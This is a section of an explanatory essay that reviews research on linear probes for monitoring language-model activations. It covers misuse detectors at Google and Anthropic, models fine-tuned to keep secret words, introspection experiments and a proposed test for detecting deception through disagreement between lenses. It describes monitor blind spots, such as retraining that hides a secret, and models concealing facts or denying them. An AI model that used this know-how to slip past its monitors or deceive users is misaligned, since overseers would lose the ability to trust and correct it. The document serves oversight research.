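The choice of rule matters most in very long texts. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts padded with code to nearly the model's limit of about a million tokens. Some of these long prompts asked for help with a cyberattack. The last column of the table covers harmless conversations about security.

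| | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts | False alarms, security conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 2% | 14% | 75% |
| Attention probe | 88% | 0% | 3% |
| Attention probe with ten-token windows | 3% | 1% | 11% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6% | 1% | 20% |

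The mean fails for the same reason as in the Toronto stories. If a 1,000-token request scores 10 at every token and the other 899,000 tokens score −1, the mean is −0.99. The attention probe has the same weakness as the softmax-weighted mean in the earlier example, because a huge number of low-weight tokens can together outweigh a few important ones.

The first two rows are the most relevant to a linear lens. Both use a linear probe trained with the mean, but in use the second takes the highest moving average instead. With that change, the probe finds nearly all the hidden attacks but also fires on three-quarters of the harmless security conversations. The moving average gives half of its weight to the newest token and 88% to the newest three, so it smooths spikes only slightly. A longer window would probably give fewer false alarms, but Kramár and colleagues report longer windows only for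 attention probes, which also pass the activations through a small network first.

The paper's preferred probe computes an attention-weighted average in each ten-token window and takes the highest of these averages. It did nearly as well on long prompts as an attention probe trained on them, and training on long prompts required 22 times the resources.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language-model judge with similar accuracy. They also combined the two by setting two thresholds on the probe's score. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This gave a slightly lower error than using Flash for every prompt, at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide.

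Google has since put probes based on this work into the public versions of Gemini. The study covers only user prompts, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag an answer while the model was still writing it.

Anthropic's system does monitor answers as the model writes them. A linear probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate language-model classifier. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd token cannot flag a whole conversation. In a trial on real traffic, the full system flagged 0.05% of conversations and used less than one-fortieth of the computation of an earlier classifier that read every conversation in full. Both companies built their probes for one narrow kind of misuse, with large datasets and a stronger classifier to check doubtful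 cases. A lens trained on 100 examples with no second stage would probably do much worse.

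## Whether a lens reads the model's processing or only the text

When a text contains the word "dog", a Dog lens provides no more information than a word search. Abdelwahab and colleagues propose using linear probes to monitor whether a model is "thinking" about a concept, which would be most useful when the text gives no sign of it. Activations sometimes contain concepts that are missing from the text, but in most experiments on this question the prompt named or described the concept. In addition, a direction that detects a concept often has little effect on what the model writes.

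### Decodable, unsaid and used

Suppose that a model has to keep the word "dog" secret in a guessing game. Someone could make three different claims about the Dog concept in its activations:

- It is decodable. A classifier can separate the activations for texts about dogs from those for other texts.
- It is present though unsaid. The Dog lens fires while the model writes "Sure, let's play", although neither the prompt nor the answer mentions dogs.
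- The model uses it. Removing the concept from the activations changes the clues that the model gives.

High accuracy on labelled texts is evidence only that a concept can be decoded. The Toronto lens that averaged word scores reached 87% for ambition before any of the model's layers had run, so a concept can be decodable without any processing by the model. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a finer measure, minimum description length, which also accounts for how hard the concept is to decode, including how much training data the probe needs. But even a concept that is very easy to decode may play no part in what the model does.

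A model's weights and the text it processes determine its activations, so anyone with a copy of the model can recompute them by running the same text. A lens can therefore detect only two kinds of information that a reader of the text would miss. The first is information that the model has inferred from the text but the reader has not. The second is information in the weights that was never in the text, such as a secret the model learned in training.

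### Monitors trained on replays of a conversation

*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) measured what a monitor gains from the exact activations that produced an answer. In the main task, a model read an anecdote from an online forum and chose between two answers to the question of whether the writer was in the wrong. It answered in a single token, without written reasoning. The researchers ran each anecdote twice, once in a neutral form and once with a hint from the user favouring one answer.

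They kept the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. A case was positive if the model had given the other answer in the neutral run, so the hint had changed its answer, and negative if it had given the same answer in both runs. The monitor had to predict this label from the hinted run alone. A reader would find this difficult because every case contains a hint followed by an answer that agrees with it.

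The researchers then made three altered replays of each hinted run and trained a separate monitor on each version. One replay kept the whole conversation but added a system prompt, which informed the model that it was about to process a replay. Another kept every word but packed the conversation into a single user message. In the third, GPT-5.4-nano lightly paraphrased the user's message. All the monitors had to predict what had happened in the original run. The table shows their AUROCs:

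| | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original run | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Added system prompt | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Confidence margin | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Model's own answer, untrained | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

The original activations gave the best results for every model, but they never beat the best replay by more than 0.014. The two replays that used the exact words kept at least 96% of the original monitors' improvement over guessing, and the paraphrases kept 79–85%. The original run also gave the best results in a second task, where a software agent decided whether to accept a code change containing a planted instruction to accept it.

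The monitors can mostly do without the particular computation that produced the answer, but this does not mean that the text alone is enough. Every replay went through the same model, so its monitor still had access to that model's representation of the anecdote. Oldfield and colleagues cite recent studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over text-only ones.

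The confidence margin needs neither a trained monitor nor the activations. It is

log p(other answer) − log p(hinted answer)

in the hinted run. If the model gave the hinted answer a probability of 99%, the margin is −4.6, and the model would probably have given that answer anyway. If the probability was 55%, the margin is −0.2, and the hint may well have made the difference. This simple score came within 0.01 to 0.05 of the best monitors, so much of what they detect could be plain uncertainty about the answer.

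All the methods did worse on anecdotes whose label changed when the researchers paraphrased them. The margin did much worse, and for one model its AUROC was 0.275 lower than on the other anecdotes. The model followed the hint in both wordings, so its answer without the hint must have differed between them. On these anecdotes, the monitors that used the original activations had the highest average for all four models, often by a larger lead than usual. Access to the original run therefore seems most valuable when small changes in wording affect the model's behaviour, and these cases are also hard for a person to predict from the text.

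In a test on Qwen3-14B, the original activations also helped a monitor that saw only the neutral run predict whether a particular hint would have changed the answer. The activations must therefore contain some information about how easily the model can be swayed before it sees a hint.

These monitors are much more powerful than linear lenses. Each one is a LoRA adapter, a set of small changes to the model's weights that switches on after the conversation ends. The adapted model answers yes or no to the question "Would the answer have changed without the hint?" It can do further computation on every earlier token and layer, while a linear lens only computes a weighted sum of a single vector. To check that the adapters could detect something absent from the text, the researchers added a random vector, with a positive or negative sign, to the activations at one token. The adapters learned to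 identify the sign. A linear lens would probably score lower on the hint task, and nobody has measured how much it would gain from the original run.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested three methods that turn activations into text, including the logit lens. A linear probe detected information about a hint in the activations, but none of the three methods turned that information into text a monitor could use. A lens trained for one specific question may therefore detect information that a general description of the activations leaves out.

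### Concepts that a model has to avoid

Telling people not to think of a white bear tends to make them think of one. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in Llama-3.1-8B. They trained linear probes for 17 concepts, such as knives, passwords and self-harm, and applied them under different instructions. A basic prompt might be "Describe an arctic environment." Other versions added an instruction to include a white bear or not to mention one. They excluded answers that mentioned a concept the model had been told not to mention.

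The table shows the average probe scores on tokens associated with the concept:

| Layer | No instruction | Told to avoid it | Told to include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 32 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The researchers conclude that forbidden concepts remain "highly recoverable" from the activations. But the prompt names the concept. At layer 0, before any layer has run, the vector for "bear" is the same after "do not mention" as after "include", so the two scores are identical. Most of the later scores could also come from that word, which a word search of the prompt would have found.

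The effect was much smaller at the last token, which is usually not part of the concept's name. The difference was greatest at layer 3, where the score rose from 0.39 to 0.67, and it shrank in deeper layers. Attention had evidently carried some information about the bear to that token, but this information was less prominent by the time the model predicted its next word.

Ramnauth and Scassellati also tried prompts that described the concept without naming it, such as a ban on mentioning "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". Averaged over concepts and layers, the score in Llama was 0.14 with no instruction, 0.55 with the description and 0.77 with the name. They argue that shared words alone cannot explain this. However, when they repeated the test on Mistral-7B, the effect was greatest at layer 0. The words that let a person identify the bear from the description could also let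 a probe detect it.

The answers give only weak evidence that the forbidden concept affected the writing. On a measure of similarity in meaning, answers written under a ban scored 0.285 for the forbidden concept, compared with 0.273 for answers written with no instruction. Answers written under a ban on something unrelated, such as flowers, scored 0.297. The comparison is not entirely fair, because about 12% of the answers in the flowers condition mentioned the concept being measured. Still, it gives little reason to think that banning a concept brings the answers closer to it in meaning. The researchers describe their evidence as correlational.

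### Thinking about aquariums while writing something else

A better test keeps the concept's name in the prompt but changes what the model has to do with it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) asked Claude models to write out a given sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In a second version, Lindsey told the models not to think about aquariums. Lindsey measured the cosine between the word's direction and the activations only at the tokens of the sentence the models wrote.

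All the models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. Both prompts contain the word, so its presence cannot explain the difference. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Lindsey also tried positive and negative statements that gave no instruction, such as "I often think about aquariums" and "I don't often think about aquariums". These produced a much smaller difference or none, so the effect is not just a response to the word "don't".

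In the older Claude models, the word was still detectable at the last layer, as if the model were close to writing it. In newer ones, such as Claude Opus 4.1, its representation faded before the last layer and so had effectively no influence on the output. A lens at a late layer would have missed it, but one about two-thirds of the way through the model could have detected it.

*Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that processes images. The model wrote a fixed sentence about a photograph of one thing after being told either to imagine a second thing or not to think about it. At layers 37 to 61, the reading for the second thing was stronger with the instruction to imagine it than with the instruction not to think about it for 95–99% of concepts. For an unrelated third concept, the figure ranged from 35% to 59%, so the change was specific to the concept in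 the instruction.

These experiments are good evidence that activations can contain a concept that the model is not writing about. They give weaker support for a lens that has to give a yes-or-no answer. Lindsey's readings spiked on some tokens with no obvious pattern, and they varied greatly between sentences and words. Most of the models also represented the word more strongly than unrelated words when told not to think about it, so a sensitive lens would detect it under both instructions. The prompt also mentioned aquariums, so a monitor with access to it would not need a lens to find the concept, but there would be no such instruction in the prompt if a model hid something of its own accord.

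### Models trained to keep a secret word

Models with a secret in their weights avoid this problem. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one secret word (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). The prompts never contain the secret word. Half the copies give clues without naming it, and the other half refuse requests to reveal it.

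Linear probes on the averaged activations of each answer identified the word, or the absence of one in the original model, more than 98% of the time, compared with about 17% for guessing. The probes worked even when the question was "What is 15 times 27?"

That result is weaker than it sounds, because the training and test examples came from the same copies. Fine-tuning probably shifts all of a copy's activations in a characteristic way, so a probe could learn to identify each copy by its shift and match it to its word. Bersia and Gaintseva point out this problem. They also report that probes trained on one kind of copy transferred to others, which counts against this explanation. But copies with the same word also shared much of their training data, so they may have shared other features.

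Bersia and Gaintseva ran a separate, more convincing test with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They trained the oracle using only the original Qwen3-8B, so it could not have learned to recognise the fine-tuned copies. It named the secret word 93% of the time when given activations from a copy that was giving a clue. The clue itself might give the word away, so they also replaced the copies' answers with fixed phrases such as "I understand." Neither the prompt nor the answer then contained any information about the word, but the oracle still did well on the copies trained to give clues. It did worse on the copies trained to refuse.

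The researchers also used a linear method, subtracting the original model's average activations from a copy's and applying the logit lens to the difference. The secret word ranked high when clue-giving copies gave clues or were told to think about the word. On unrelated questions and refusals, it often ranked much lower, sometimes hardly better than with shuffled labels. So the probes' accuracy on arithmetic is better evidence that fine-tuning left a lasting trace than that the model is thinking about the secret word while it multiplies.

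Retraining the oracle on the secret-keeping model made it worse at naming the secret word. For the copies of the model trained only on clue-giving, the original oracle named the word 94% of the time on average, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a copy with a different word and 35% for oracles trained on a copy with the same word. Linear probes could still find the word inside the oracles that failed to name it, so the information had reached those oracles but not their answers.

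A linear lens could develop a similar blind spot for a simpler reason. Suppose ordinary text scores 0 along the Leaf direction and text about leaves scores 4, so the threshold is halfway, at 2. If fine-tuning adds 3 to every score, the old lens fires on ordinary text, which reveals the secret. A lens retrained on the new model has negatives at 3 and positives at 7, so its threshold moves to 5 and it no longer detects the secret. The label-free repair that Duan proposed for outdated lenses could also hide the secret, since it converts the new model's normal state into the old one's. Keeping the original lens and comparing its average score before and after an update may be worthwhile, even if the lens is no longer accurate on single texts.

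### Testing use by changing activations

The best way to find out whether a model uses a concept is to change the concept in its activations and look for a change in behaviour. Lindsey tested Claude this way. After Claude read a sentence, Lindsey forced it to answer with an unrelated word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude usually said this was an accident. But when Lindsey added the direction for "bread" to the activations at the earlier sentence, Claude more often claimed that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason.

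The direction for a random word had less effect, and the direction for "bread" did not help if Lindsey added it only after the forced answer. So the model's reply depended on the specific content of its earlier activations. Lindsey made these directions by subtracting activations for other text, which is close to a difference in means. The model therefore uses at least some directions of this kind.

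If models could reliably report what is in their activations, people might not need lenses. In a separate experiment, Lindsey told models that someone might inject a thought, then added a concept's direction to their activations and asked whether they noticed anything. With the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the experiment with large open models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. These models could detect something unusual even when they could not reliably identify the concept, and they sometimes made one up. Lindsey found the ability strongest in the most capable models tested. Those models are much older than Anthropic's current ones, so newer models may do better.

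### Detection without correction

Hallucination probes gave a much more negative result. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) put 500 trivia questions to seven models, ranging from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, and trained probes to predict which answers would be wrong. They then computed the difference between the mean activations for wrong and right answers, and added multiples of it to the activations just before the model began to answer. They tried three strengths in each direction. No wrong answer became right in any of the 42 combinations of model, direction and strength.

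This fits the earlier AxBench finding that directions can detect a concept well but steer badly. Roy and colleagues suggest that the probes may detect something that accompanies hallucination without causing it. They also acknowledge that the intervention may have been too limited, since it changed only one layer at one position.

A further reason for caution is that a model can correct an answer only if it knows the right one. If it never learned who won a race in 1934, a direction for truthfulness can't supply the name. A fairer test would also measure whether the model became more hesitant or declined to answer. The count of exactly zero is also surprising, because the models gave about 2,400 wrong answers between them, and an edit that changed many answers would probably correct a few by luck. The edits may have been too weak to change much, or so strong that they made the answers useless.

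The probes were also poor detectors, with a best AUROC between 0.58 and 0.73. The average probability that the model gave to its own words was a better detector in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.02 to 0.10. The probes do offer an early warning, because they can give a score before the model has written anything, but this advantage is uncertain. In Pythia-1.4B, AUROC was 0.66 before the first word and 0.58 four tokens later, but this was the only model where the difference remained significant after Roy and colleagues corrected for testing seven models.

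### Tracing where a probe's score comes from

Circuit tracing can show which parts of a model's computation produce a lens's score. It usually starts from the score of the next token and works backwards. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) started from a probe's score instead. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, networks that approximate an MLP's output as a sum of a few active features. This made each feature's contribution easy to follow from layer to layer, so they could graph the features that raised or lowered the probe's score.

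For each prompt they made one graph for the probe and one for the next token, and compared the effects of removing different groups of features. In Gemma-2-2B the results for two of their four concepts were:

| Features removed | Toxicity total | Next token changed | Truthfulness total | Next token changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 102.5 | 0% | 41.9 | 0% |
| Only in the probe's graph | 41.3 | 0% | 29.8 | 25% |
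| Only in the token's graph | 101.8 | 100% | 41.8 | 100% |
| In both graphs | 36.5 | 38% | 2.9 | 67% |

Palit and colleagues conclude that a model uses separate mechanisms to represent a concept and to generate its output. The toxicity results seem to support this, because removing the probe's own features cut the total by 60% without changing any next token.

However, the design partly guarantees that outcome. A feature is missing from the token's graph because it contributed little to the token, so removing it should not change the token. Removing the features found in both graphs reduced the toxicity total even further and changed the next token 38% of the time, and these features accounted for nearly all of the truthfulness total. Much of what these probes detect therefore overlaps with what the model uses to choose its next word. The experiment also covers only one token, and a model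 that recognises abuse might first write "The" and respond to the abuse several words later. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features found only in the truthfulness probe's graph had almost no effect on the probe's total, so the method does not work equally well in every case.

Its most useful result for lenses may be the list of features behind each score:

- Toxicity depended heavily on two features in the first layer. One responds to insults about people's intelligence or sanity, the other to strong swear words and slurs.
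- For sentiment, the most informative feature responded about equally to positive and negative film reviews. It seems to detect the kind of text rather than the opinion.
- For truthfulness, an important feature responded to place names. Many false statements in the dataset put a city in the wrong country.
- A feature for reasoning responded to comparisons between two options. It was in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and of none of the prompts that only required recalling a fact.

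The truthfulness probe may still have combined the place names with something more useful, but anyone who found that feature would want to test the lens on statements that don't mention places. This kind of tracing could reveal a spurious cue before the lens fails on new text. But it needs transcoders for the model, and these can merge or miss features. Tracing all 7,947 of HatCat's lenses would take a lot of work, but tracing the Deception lens on a few dozen prompts seems manageable.

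### Whether disagreement reveals deception

HatCat's plan is to treat a significant disagreement between what the activation lenses and the text lenses detect as deception. The secret-word models show that lenses can detect such a disagreement, because activations can contain a concept that leaves no trace in the text. But a model can leave a concept unsaid without deceiving anyone. In the guessing game, the user knows that there is a secret word, yet the activation lens for Leaf and the text lens for Leaf would disagree for most of the game.

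The experiments suggest several other innocent causes, and each needs a different check:

| Innocent cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction in the prompt | Describing a kitchen without mentioning knives | Run the text lenses on the prompt as well as the answer |
| Quoted material | Continuing a harassment report that quotes the abuse | Find out which tokens raised the score |
| An open secret | Refusing to reveal a password | Ask whether the user has reason to think that nothing is being withheld |
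| A trace of fine-tuning | A Leaf score during arithmetic | Measure the lens's average on unrelated questions |
| A spurious cue | A truthfulness lens that responds to place names | Test the lens on near misses |

If deception is rare, disagreement between the lenses has the same false-alarm problem as a single Deception lens. Even if one answer in 1,000 was deceptive and the lenses disagreed in 90% of deceptive answers and 5% of honest ones, only about 2% of disagreements would involve deception. A disagreement would be a good reason to examine an answer more closely, but not enough to conclude that the model was lying.

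Agreement between the two sets of lenses is not reassuring either, because they can agree even when a claim is false, as in the earlier example of the unsafe bridge. Training can also change a model so that probes stop detecting a behaviour that the model still shows.

Researchers could test the method fairly, based on the secret-word models, by giving a model the same hidden fact in three situations: a guessing game, a conversation where it openly declines to reveal the fact, and one where it denies having any such information. Only the denial is deceptive. If the lenses disagree equally in all three, they are detecting concealment in general. If they disagree clearly more for the denial, the disagreement may be a sign of deception. The test should use several facts and several fine-tuned copies, and keep some copies out of training, so that a lens can't succeed by recognising a copy.

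When the lenses disagree, a developer could run the model a second time without the suspected influence, such as a suspicious tool result or an incentive in the prompt. Oldfield and colleagues got their labels this way, by removing the hint and comparing the answers. If the model recommends a product only when the prompt mentions a commission, and its answer does not disclose this, the comparison is much stronger evidence than the lenses' disagreement. Repeating the comparison with several wordings helps, because some of the models' answers changed with a light paraphrase. It is unclear how to apply this method when the motive comes from training and nothing in the prompt can be removed, and a reliable Deception lens would be most valuable in that case.
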